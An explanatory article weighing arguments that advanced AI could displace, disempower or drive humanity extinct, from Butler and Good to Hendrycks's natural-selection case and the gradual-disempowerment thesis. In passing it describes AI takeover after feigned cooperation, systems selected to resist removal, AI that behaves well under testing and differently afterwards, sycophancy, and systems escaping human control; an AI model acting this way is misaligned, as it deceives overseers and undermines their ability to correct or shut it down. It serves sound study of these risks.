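# Could non-human intelligence drive humanity extinct in the long run? The arguments for and against

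## What does it mean to say that humanity could be displaced by non-human intelligence?

Humanity would be displaced by non-human intelligence if machines took over the roles and resources that humans now hold and the decisions they now make. Non-human intelligence means any non-human agent, or system of agents, that reasons and acts. In this debate it is almost always advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The idea of displacement goes back at least to 1863. Some writers have since made a stronger claim, the either-or claim, that humanity must either coordinate on the scale of a superorganism or lose its place to non-human intelligence. A superorganism is a group, such as an ant colony, whose members depend on one another and have so little internal conflict that the group acts and evolves as one individual.

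Human extinction is a further step beyond displacement and the either-or claim, neither of which necessarily involves death. Writers on the subject often treat evidence for one outcome as evidence for another.

### Extinction, displacement, disempowerment, takeover and alignment

Human extinction means that no living members of the human species remain. It can happen without a non-human intelligence displacing anyone. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000) repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's warning that tiny self-replicating machines, tough enough to out-compete real bacteria, could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Such replicators would not need to reason or take over anyone's job to kill everyone.

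Humanity could be displaced without anyone dying. *Robots* (The Futurist, 1999) reports the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that humanity could enter a long retirement as early as 2050, when robots would do all the work, surpass people physically and mentally, and supply them with wealth and health. People would lose their jobs but keep their power if they still owned the robots and passed the laws, whereas they would be disempowered as well as displaced if machines also held the property and made the decisions.

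Disempowerment means that humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if people stay well off, and absolute if they cannot meet basic needs. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people, gave an early description of it in a passage that Joy reprinted with some discomfort. He described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Society then grows so complex that humans can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without anyone deliberately handing over power or any machine seizing it. The process, in which humans are replaced step by step in the economy, culture and the state, is now called gradual disempowerment.

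Humans can also disempower one another without any machines. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives the example of the spread of agriculture. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they supported larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The definition doesn't require extinction or takeover, and it leaves open whether the result would be bad.

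Takeover means that AI systems deliberately seize control against human wishes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes one version in which a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then suddenly turns hostile. A successful takeover disempowers people, but it need not kill them or even take their jobs. A system that had seized the armed forces and the banks might still need humans to run the power stations, and would then have a reason to keep them alive.

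Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or a social system, does what humans want. It is a property of systems, whereas the other four terms describe things that could happen to humanity. Even if every machine is well aligned, the outcome for people may be bad. In the second scenario in Kaczynski's passage, the machines perfectly obey a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, while a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out, or keep them as contented dependants with hobbies. In each case the society fails most of its members, even though every machine does what its owner wants. Poor alignment also does not necessarily lead to any of the other four outcomes, since a badly aligned system may be too weak to do damage.

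### From Butler to Bostrom

Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, set out the idea four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. His letter of 13 June 1863 to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, was titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". He argued that machines develop as species do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He concluded that because people keep making machines better at regulating themselves, machines will eventually rule the earth.

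Butler expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, rather than go extinct. He thought they would probably live better than in their present "wild state", because machines need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He added that this dependence would last only until the machines' own "reproductive organs" had developed. His tone is half joking (he imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines"), but he proposed destroying every machine. If people found that impossible, he wrote, this would prove that their servitude had already begun. Butler later worked the theme into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the mathematician Alan Turing cited when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

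The statistician I. J. Good proposed a faster mechanism. In a research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) considered a machine good enough to design a better machine. An "explosion" would follow, and he left open whether it would lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, "a possible route to world government". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

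The version that later writers quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings sometimes drop this condition, as Gizmodo did by ending the quotation just before it. Good nonetheless supported building such a machine, and the paper's abstract opens with the assertion that the survival of man depends on doing so early.

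Butler's humans survived because machines needed them, but Moravec expected that need to end. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that humans now pass on much of their culture outside their genes, in books and computers, but that this culture still needs biological people to carry it. He argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He described humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and did not regret this. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots as generally competent as humans between 2030 and 2040, and called them either a worthy successor to humanity or humanity itself in a new form, depending on one's point of view.

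His later book *Robot*, which Joy quotes at length, describes how displacement could lead to extinction. When the Panama isthmus rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that robot industries would do the same to people in a completely free market. They would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices up until humans could not afford the necessities of life. He added that governments could tax the robots' output and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. The comfortable retirement and the extinction are two stages of the same forecast, and how long the first lasts depends on politics. The marsupial analogy cannot show that extinction must follow, and Butler's analogy of horses and dogs suggests that it need not, since those animals live on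 under a species that outcompetes them.

Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these arguments to a wide readership in 2000. He added that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines differ from earlier dangerous technologies because they can copy themselves. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that Joy's remedy, "relinquishment" of research on self-replicating technologies, would not work because their development was inevitable. He argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. They disagreed about whether people can jointly decline a technology, and the either-or claim depends on the answer.

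The philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the question in 2003 by defining existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Assadi quotes this definition and lists Bostrom's work of 2004 and 2014 among the relatively few extended treatments of evolutionary futures. Assadi also takes an extreme case from Bostrom, in which digital minds have already replaced humans as the world's main inhabitants. If consciousness does not help these minds compete economically, they might lose it and be succeeded by minds with no experiences at all.

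Bostrom's definition covers both extinction and permanent loss of potential. The "extinction doctrine" in the survey by Amadori and colleagues similarly covers both the end of the species and its permanent disempowerment. Grouping these outcomes is reasonable when asking how much of the future's value is at risk, but unhelpful when asking whether there will still be humans, because experts who expect subjugation get the same label as those who expect extinction.

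### The either-or claim in five premises

The either-or claim has no standard version, and its versions differ on what happens if coordination fails. In *Superorganism*, Peter Corning (2023) describes humanity as part of an emerging global superorganism that needs collective self-governance. Without it, he fears mass starvation, waves of desperate migrants and lethal social conflict. In his account, the danger to people comes from other people, and machines play no part.

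Another version includes AI in the organism. It proposes that people, institutions and AI systems become parts of one hybrid in which none can function without the others, much as free-living bacteria became the mitochondria inside animal cells. Otherwise, it warns, humans will face conflict with machines or rule by them, and nothing would prevent machine rulers from eventually discarding humans. A reader could accept Corning's warning about human conflict and reject this one about machines. The hybrid would also be a partial displacement, because machines would share in decisions that humans once made alone.

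Stated so that it concerns machines, the claim has four premises, plus a fifth if its conclusion is to be extinction:

1. Machines can match humans in every role that confers power.
2. Uncoordinated competition rewards their use.
3. Those who abstain lose out.
4. Only coordination close to a superorganism's can stop this.
5. Displaced humans eventually die out.

The first three premises imply displacement wherever nothing restrains competition, and premise 4 leaves only one way to avoid it. Writers usually leave premise 5 unstated, though Moravec gave a mechanism for it. Butler held that premise 5 is false for as long as machines need human labor.

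Premises 4 and 5 are also the most contested. Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and strong defensive advantage, meaning a state of technology in which a group can ignore its competitors and still maintain its position. States that keep a treaty remain separate and have conflicting interests, so they are far less unified than an ant colony, and defensive advantage requires no coordination. If either multilateral coordination or defensive advantage would be enough, premise 4 is false.

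People who disagree about premise 1 mostly disagree about how much it covers. Good's definition covers intellectual work, and Moravec extended the forecast to nearly every physical and mental function. But some power, such as a shareholder's or a voter's, rests on law rather than performance, so a machine that would vote more wisely does not gain a vote by doing so. Some of the experts whom Amadori and colleagues group under a "replacement doctrine" expect near-complete automation of human labour but still expect humans to stay in the economy as owners of capital and consumers.

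Premises 2 and 3 hold only if machines are cheaper or better than people, since a machine that is only as good as a surgeon and costs ten times as much displaces no surgeons. In some cases, those who abstain from a technology have also lost little so far. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although they could probably compete better if they relaxed the rules. Assadi suspects that this freedom to abstain may be temporary.

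### Three senses of "plausible"

People who call extinction by AI plausible may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that nothing we know rules it out. One coherent story is enough to support this claim, and Moravec's story about prices is sufficient even if the reader thinks it very unlikely to come true.

A stronger sense of "could" is that the outcome is likely enough to plan for. How likely that is depends on the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *d*. On an expected-value view, it is worth paying for when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Households insure against fires they don't expect to have, and someone who thinks extinction is improbable can support expensive measures against it for the same reason. Joy asked for great caution if extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome". Extinction doesn't have to be likely to justify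 that caution, but a bare possibility isn't enough.

In the strongest sense, the claim means that the outcome is more likely than not. An argument that needs several premises to be true can support that claim only if each premise is very likely. If each of the five premises had a probability of 85 per cent, given the ones before it, the probability that all five were true would be about 44 per cent. That figure would not be the probability of extinction by AI, because extinction could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, a takeover by the only advanced system in the world would not require competition between its users.

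Assadi uses the same multiplication in the opposite direction. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when world government, multilateral coordination and defensive advantage are all absent, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50 per cent chance, given that the previous ones have failed, must therefore put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to give each condition about an 80 per cent chance. Assadi does not endorse a particular number and concludes only that dismissing the possibility requires a specific set of confident beliefs. This supports the weakest sense of "plausible" and perhaps the middle one, and it concerns a future that nobody chose, in which humans may well still be alive.

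## Why would competition favour machines over people?

Two of the either-or claim's premises are that uncoordinated competition rewards the use of machines and that those who abstain lose out. Both rest on an argument from evolutionary biology. When things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, the traits that spread best become common, whether or not anyone likes them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, applied this argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He concluded that competition will push companies and armies to give AI systems more and more roles, and that the most successful systems will be selfish. These conclusions need separate tests because a machine can take someone's job while remaining perfectly obedient.

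### Selection without genes

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants multiply faster than others. None of these requires DNA. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, meet all three. Browsers differed, each version built on the last, and users left Internet Explorer for rivals such as Chrome. Microsoft eventually abandoned Internet Explorer and built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

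AI systems meet the conditions too, and Hendrycks's critics agree. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) accepts that GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini are variants, that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent, and that the best systems survive in the market while the others disappear. Developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before, so traits are passed on even when nobody copies a whole system. Firms that use AI also meet the conditions, because they differ in how much they delegate to machines, their managers imitate successful rivals, and some grow while others fail.

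An equation that George Price published in 1970 gives the size of the effect:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is how much of a trait an individual has, *w* is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term covers Δ*z*, the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors. If *z* is the share of decisions that a firm leaves to AI, and firms that delegate more also grow faster, average delegation across the economy rises even if no firm changes its habits. People's wishes matter only if they alter *w*, by making unpopular systems fail, or Δ*z*, by redesigning each generation. Strong enough redesign can outweigh the covariance term, and much of the dispute over Hendrycks's argument is about whether it will be that strong.

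By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without malice, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems could be selfish without malice too. An AI that must not break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so a company using the second kind will tend to win. People will also be quicker to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one their daily operations depend on. Over time, the systems still running will be the ones that are hard to remove, even if none of them wants to survive.

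This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish, which would include some payroll software. Selection could therefore favour "selfish" AI without favouring AI that would attack people.

Cooperation also evolves, and Hendrycks considers whether it could protect humans. People often help one another because they expect something in return, but he argues that this would restrain AI systems only while humans had something to offer them. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens have little to offer in return. Animals also help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, so he expects favouritism towards kin to work against humans.

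### The spread of farming

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming, which shows that competition can change almost everyone's way of life without anyone deciding on it. Farmers won through greater numbers despite their poorer health, and the change took thousands of years. Nobody could have stopped it, because Stone Age people had no technology for coordinating across the world. Jared Diamond, who writes on the history of human societies, called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, since no one chose it. He presents the role of competition as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, not a settled one.

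The analogy fits firms better than people. A band of hunter-gatherers could survive by taking up farming, and a human-run firm can survive by handing its decisions to AI, but the firm's clerks cannot become software. The farmers who outcompeted hunter-gatherers were also human, and many hunter-gatherers joined them. The spread of farming is good evidence that people can end up in a future they would have refused, but poor evidence about whether they would survive if machines won.

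Competition looks weaker today. Countries keep costly rules, religions last for centuries, and few states disappear for making bad decisions. Assadi gives two reasons this may not last. First, wealth per person is far above subsistence, so people have room to do unprofitable things. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much, wealth must eventually stop growing, and population could then catch up. Second, technology has changed so fast that no set of practices has had time to drive out the others before conditions changed again. If progress slows, selection will have longer to act. Both arguments depend on distant conditions, and Assadi gives no date for either.

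In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom extended the argument from ways of life to minds. Much of what people value, such as humour, music and play, may have evolved because it helped them attract partners and allies. If these activities no longer bring an advantage, agents that spend time on them will multiply more slowly than agents that only work. In one of his scenarios, software copies of human minds reproduce until wages fall to subsistence level, and the copies that never rest do best. Bostrom offered these as possibilities to guard against, and used them to dispute the belief that evolution tends towards better forms of life, since it could go on producing complex, intelligent agents after removing everything that made their existence worthwhile.

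### A worked example

A modest advantage in growth becomes dominance if it lasts long enough. Suppose that AI-run firms produce 1 per cent of the world's output and grow by 10 per cent a year, while human-run firms produce the other 99 per cent and grow by 3 per cent. After *t* years, the ratio of AI-run to human-run output is

(1/99) × (1.10/1.03)^*t*

AI-run firms produce half of all output when this ratio reaches 1. That happens when *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.03), which is about 70 years. If AI-run firms grow by 30 per cent a year instead, it takes about 20. The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates and much less on the starting share:

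| Starting share of AI-run firms | Their yearly growth | Yearly growth of human-run firms | Years until they produce half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3% | about 476 |
| 1% | 10% | 3% | about 70 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3% | about 105 |
| 1% | 30% | 3% | about 20 |

In the 70-year case, AI-run firms would still have only about 9 per cent of output after 35 years, so someone living then could reasonably regard them as a minor part of the economy. Human-run firms would lose share but never shrink, and by year 70 they would produce almost eight times as much as at the start. This arithmetic supports relative displacement, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone would go hungry.

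The model leaves out most of the factors that would decide the outcome. It treats the growth rates as fixed, although 10 per cent a year for 70 years multiplies output almost 800 times, and land or energy might run short long before that. If both kinds of firm had to bid for the same scarce resources, human-run output could fall in absolute terms, which is the route to extinction Moravec described. The model also keeps the two groups separate, whereas real firms would switch from human to AI management when they saw rivals profit from it, so the change could come much faster than in the table. But humans might own the AI-run firms, buy what they sell and tax what they earn, and so might keep power without managing them. Most importantly, the advantage of seven percentage points is an assumption. A tax could remove it, as could customers' preference for dealing with people.

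### Breeding or wild evolution?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects the comparison with evolved creatures. Boudry quotes him arguing that AI systems never went through natural selection and so did not need a survival instinct, which leaves their intelligence free to serve "whatever goals we set for it". *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI, likewise contrasts evolved humans with engineered machines, and attributes much speculation about AI to a habit of treating it like an organism.

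LeCun's point is a good answer to anyone who infers a desire for power from intelligence alone, but a weaker one to Hendrycks, who claims that selection on AI has already begun and that systems can survive without any drive to persist.

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) challenges Hendrycks's argument more directly. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that a process can meet them and still be only marginally Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places cases of evolution along several dimensions. The more that intelligent agents direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, and the less reason there is to expect it to produce selfishness.

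Their main example is dogs, which evolve through variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Most dogs are nevertheless friendly, because breeders put down those that attack people or stop them from mating. Biologists treat an animal as domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that standard, Boudry notes, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, whereas AI systems clearly qualify. People decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing and reproducing in the wild.

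The way developers make these systems supports this description. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls training the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model in small steps so that it scores better on an objective the developers choose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because people select AI for usefulness, it should turn out submissive rather than domineering. It warns of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please its users even when that means confirming their delusions.

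Sycophancy, however, weakens the optimists' case. Few developers set out to build models that flatter people, but they rewarded answers that people liked, and this encouraged flattery. Like breeders, developers get the traits that their selection rule rewards, which may differ from the traits they want.

The domestication objection also doesn't rule out displacement, because it shows at most that AI systems need not become selfish. Tractors had no drives at all, and manufacturers controlled every detail of their design, but they still displaced working horses because farmers who used them could farm more land at lower cost. People could likewise gradually lose their roles to perfectly domesticated AI through individual purchasing decisions.

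### Breeders who compete

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied that breeders are themselves under selection. A developer who removes every ruthless trait from an AI system may end up with a less effective product and lose the market to a less careful rival. The pressure could be even stronger in war. He imagines leaders who put the chance of losing control of autonomous weapons at 10 per cent, but believe they are certain to lose the war if they hold back and the enemy does not. Such leaders might accept the risk, and all sides would then be selecting AI systems for effectiveness in battle.

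Boudry answers that fierce competition between companies need not make their products ruthless. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Public pressure also made nuclear power safer, to the point where Boudry considers the rules excessive. He adds that no government, however hostile, wants weapons that attack their makers.

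In these cases the harm falls on customers and is easy to see, which may not be true of AI. A plane crash, for example, kills the airline's own customers, and everybody hears about it. Customers are much worse at policing harm that falls on other people or that they cannot see. Volkswagen, which Hendrycks uses as an example, fitted its cars with software that lowered emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. The buyers were not the main victims and had no easy way of knowing. An AI system that behaves well under testing and differently afterwards would create the same difficulty. When a company replaces its staff with AI, the customer may have no complaint, since the product is cheaper and the loss falls on somebody else.

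*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models mathematically when selection would favour AI behaviour that benefits humans. In the model, an AI lineage that helps people reproduces less in the short term, but people can help it in return by restoring systems after failures or by giving more resources to the lineages they favour. The model does not assume that the AI cares about human welfare. Selection favours whatever behaviour gives the highest compound growth over good and bad periods, which can be a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour.

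An invented example shows how a lineage that mixes two behaviours can outgrow lineages that stick to one. Suppose self-directed systems triple their numbers in a good year but fall to a fifth of them in a bad one, when nobody repairs them. Helpful systems grow by a fifth in a good year and hold steady in a bad one. Over one year of each kind, a self-directed lineage shrinks to 0.6 times its starting size (3 × 0.2), while a helpful one grows to 1.2 times (1.2 × 1). A lineage whose members split evenly between the two behaviours each year multiplies by 2.1 in the good year and 0.6 in the bad one, ending at 1.26 times its starting size, which is more than either pure strategy achieves.

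In the model, selection does not favour helpful behaviour if people aim their help with less than a certain accuracy, even when AI systems cannot repair themselves. Domestication would then depend on whether breeders can tell a helpful system from one that merely looks helpful, a distinction the emissions regulators failed to make.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows on a small scale how a simple selection rule can go wrong. AI agents compete in a simulated market, each following a written prompt. When an agent goes bankrupt, the experimenters pick one of the five most profitable agents at random and give the replacement an altered copy of its prompt. In a comparison version, any agent's prompt can be copied. Under selection for profit, the agents developed undesirable traits that the experimenters had not directly rewarded. This happened because some traits share a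 mechanism, so selecting for one also brings the other. The experimenters designed the market to demonstrate this effect, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often it would in a real economy. They also had full control of reproduction throughout, so such control does not guarantee the traits one wants.

The two sides differ mainly on how long people will keep that control. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think current trends may soon make AI capable of genuine Darwinian evolution. They also warn, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, that imperfect attempts to control reproduction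 would select for systems that escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of advanced AI would be very dangerous, and he and Friederich had already written that AIs which "go feral" could gravely threaten human societies. But he argues that the three researchers overstate how close this is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that where a threat is serious or irreversible, uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. This supports acting early but does not settle how near the threat is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can do little with the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

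Humans may also gradually lose control over which AI systems multiply, without any system escaping. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors, so that the traits of later systems depend partly on how successfully earlier ones produced descendants. Humans would at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. If they came to base those decisions on the systems' own advice, the systems would be doing much of the selecting, even though humans still formally made the decisions.

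Advanced AI might also weaken selection, a possibility Assadi takes seriously. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, they could store complex values without copying errors, and people could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Selection needs variation, and these features could remove it. But this would protect people only if nearly all important AI systems worked this way, because a single line that was free to change and grew faster as a result would bring selection back.

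### Those who welcome a successor

Some people who expect machines to replace humanity are content with this. Moravec was an early example. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, argues that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and that this is acceptable because they are part of the universe's larger movement towards complexity. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page has defended the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that letting digital minds go free will almost certainly turn out well.

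Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or possibly enhanced humans, will inevitably succeed present-day humans. He reasoned that no authority speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He thought people could choose whether to be proud of their successors as offspring or horrified by them as strangers.

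Hendrycks accepts much of Sutton's forecast, at least for a world without strong safeguards, but finds Sutton's attitude to it alarming. He accuses the successionists of confusing evolution with progress. The farming case supports him, since farming won out even though it left early farmers hungrier and sicker. He argues that evolution needn't be good for the machines either, because rivals in an arms race can put everything into weapons and armour and end up no better off than their ancestors. In his view, even someone who cares only about filling the universe with digital life has little reason to hurry, because each year of delay might lose a few galaxies, while a botched transition could lose all of them.

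Some successionists would welcome only certain kinds of successor. Daniel Faggella, who popularised the phrase "worthy successor", uses it for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would prefer it to determine the future of life. His criteria include consciousness. This view avoids the objection that successionists treat whatever wins as good, but it is hard to reconcile with leaving the outcome to competition because, as Bostrom pointed out, competition could eliminate consciousness if it gave no competitive advantage. Someone who wants a worthy successor therefore needs a way to restrain competition at least as much as someone who wants no successor.

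The forecast has to be judged on its own evidence, and its weakest step is probably the claim about authority. No one speaks for humanity today, but succession would be inevitable only if that stayed true and none of the substitutes Assadi considers, such as treaties or strong defences, could be enough.

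## Could people lose control even if no AI tries to take it?

Machines could do most of the world's work while people still owned them, taxed them and voted on the rules. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (ICML 2025) that this arrangement would probably not last. In their view, institutions serve people largely because they need people's labour, taxes, soldiers and attention. If AI could supply these instead, people might lose control even if no AI system tried to take it.

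### The argument in six claims

The argument applies the idea of alignment to economies, cultures and states. It makes six claims:

1. These systems broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways: deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
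3. If AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If enough of them fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

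The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd, so the ruler has to consider their feelings even if no law or vote requires it. This kind of restraint is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Deliberate restraints such as elections also depend on it, since an election result has little effect unless officials, police and soldiers act on it. Even a perfectly obedient AI could remove this restraint, because a machine that drives a tank as ordered replaces a soldier who might have refused.

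### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US gross domestic product (GDP) at about 60 per cent and consumer spending at about 70 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one measures income and the other measures spending. Production depends on people because firms have to pay them for their work and then earn the money back by making things they want. AI could replace workers, as well as the managers and investors who decide what to build. Unless people had another source of income, their spending would fall along with their wages, and firms might sell mostly to one another. People would be relatively disempowered if they lived better than today but their purchases were too small a part of the economy to steer it. They would be absolutely disempowered if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they could not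 afford food or housing, as Moravec predicted.

Culture depends on people because they make it, choose it and pass it on. A movement that persuaded its followers to starve would not last long. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, is one of the argument's main critics, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls this a great point. He agrees that cultural change has so far stayed within limits that keep people alive and economically productive, and that those limits would no longer apply once human labour was obsolete. AI systems could write the songs and the news, teach children and keep lonely people company. If people enjoyed all this but no longer had much effect on which ideas spread, they would be relatively disempowered. Absolute disempowerment would mean that ideas hostile to human survival could flourish, because the machines spreading them would keep working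 even if people died.

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and it has to keep enough of them content to avoid a revolt. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and AI systems could do the work of clerks, police officers and soldiers. Politicians might still sign laws but rely on AI to draft them and to explain existing ones. Citizens would be relatively disempowered if the state kept them comfortable but they could no longer change what it did. They would be absolutely disempowered if it stopped protecting or feeding them and automated security forces made rebellion hopeless.

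States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, compares a future state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that governments funded by oil have little incentive to look after their people, and that most of these people live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public services and many government jobs. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens live fairly well but cannot vote their rulers out. Norway also has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before drilling began. The comparison partly supports the claim that governments listen less to people whose taxes they do not need. It doesn't show that control passes to anything non-human, because humans rule all of these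 countries.

### How a loss in one weakens the others

Suppose AI replaces most of a country's workers. They can no longer strike, and the government no longer depends on their income tax, so they have less power to demand a share of the new wealth. AI companies have more money to lobby for rules that help them grow. The same companies, or the government, run the systems that produce most of what people read and watch, which makes it harder for the former workers to agree on what has gone wrong and organise against it. With less political influence, they get less protection for whatever income they have left.

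*Memetic Capture* (2026) traces the process to culture, because culture shapes the values people bring to politics and the economy. In its account, a distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to weak regulation, and weak regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The paper presents social media as proof that this loop has already begun, asserting that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The only work it cites for this dates from 2014, before most of the elections people usually have in mind. It is still disputed how much the algorithms changed any election result, so the loop is better read as a hypothesis.

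In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that critics play a shell game, relying on whichever system is not under discussion. He describes people who accept that automation could destroy most human economic power but answer that the state will redistribute the wealth. Asked why the state would do so, they may appeal to culture, which in turn depends on the economy and the state.

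Davidson asks why the loops would not work in the other direction. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present, so each might help repair the others. For example, a healthy democracy could tax AI profits before its citizens lost their influence. The best answer is probably that AI would weaken all three at once, whereas in most past crises at least one stayed strong. But this answer depends on how quickly AI arrives and whether people act first, neither of which can be inferred from the feedback loops alone.

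Even a severe loss of influence might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this definition, a country that spent ten years under AI-written laws but could still repeal them would not be permanently disempowered.

### Living on capital

People without wages could live on what they own. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can make more copies, so competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

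If AI greatly increases output, a modest tax could replace the wages workers lose. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI then triples output to 300 and reduces wages to zero, so owners receive everything. A 20 per cent tax would raise 60 units, enough to give the former workers as a group what they used to earn. But they used to earn those units by doing something others needed, and would now receive them because a government chooses to collect the tax.

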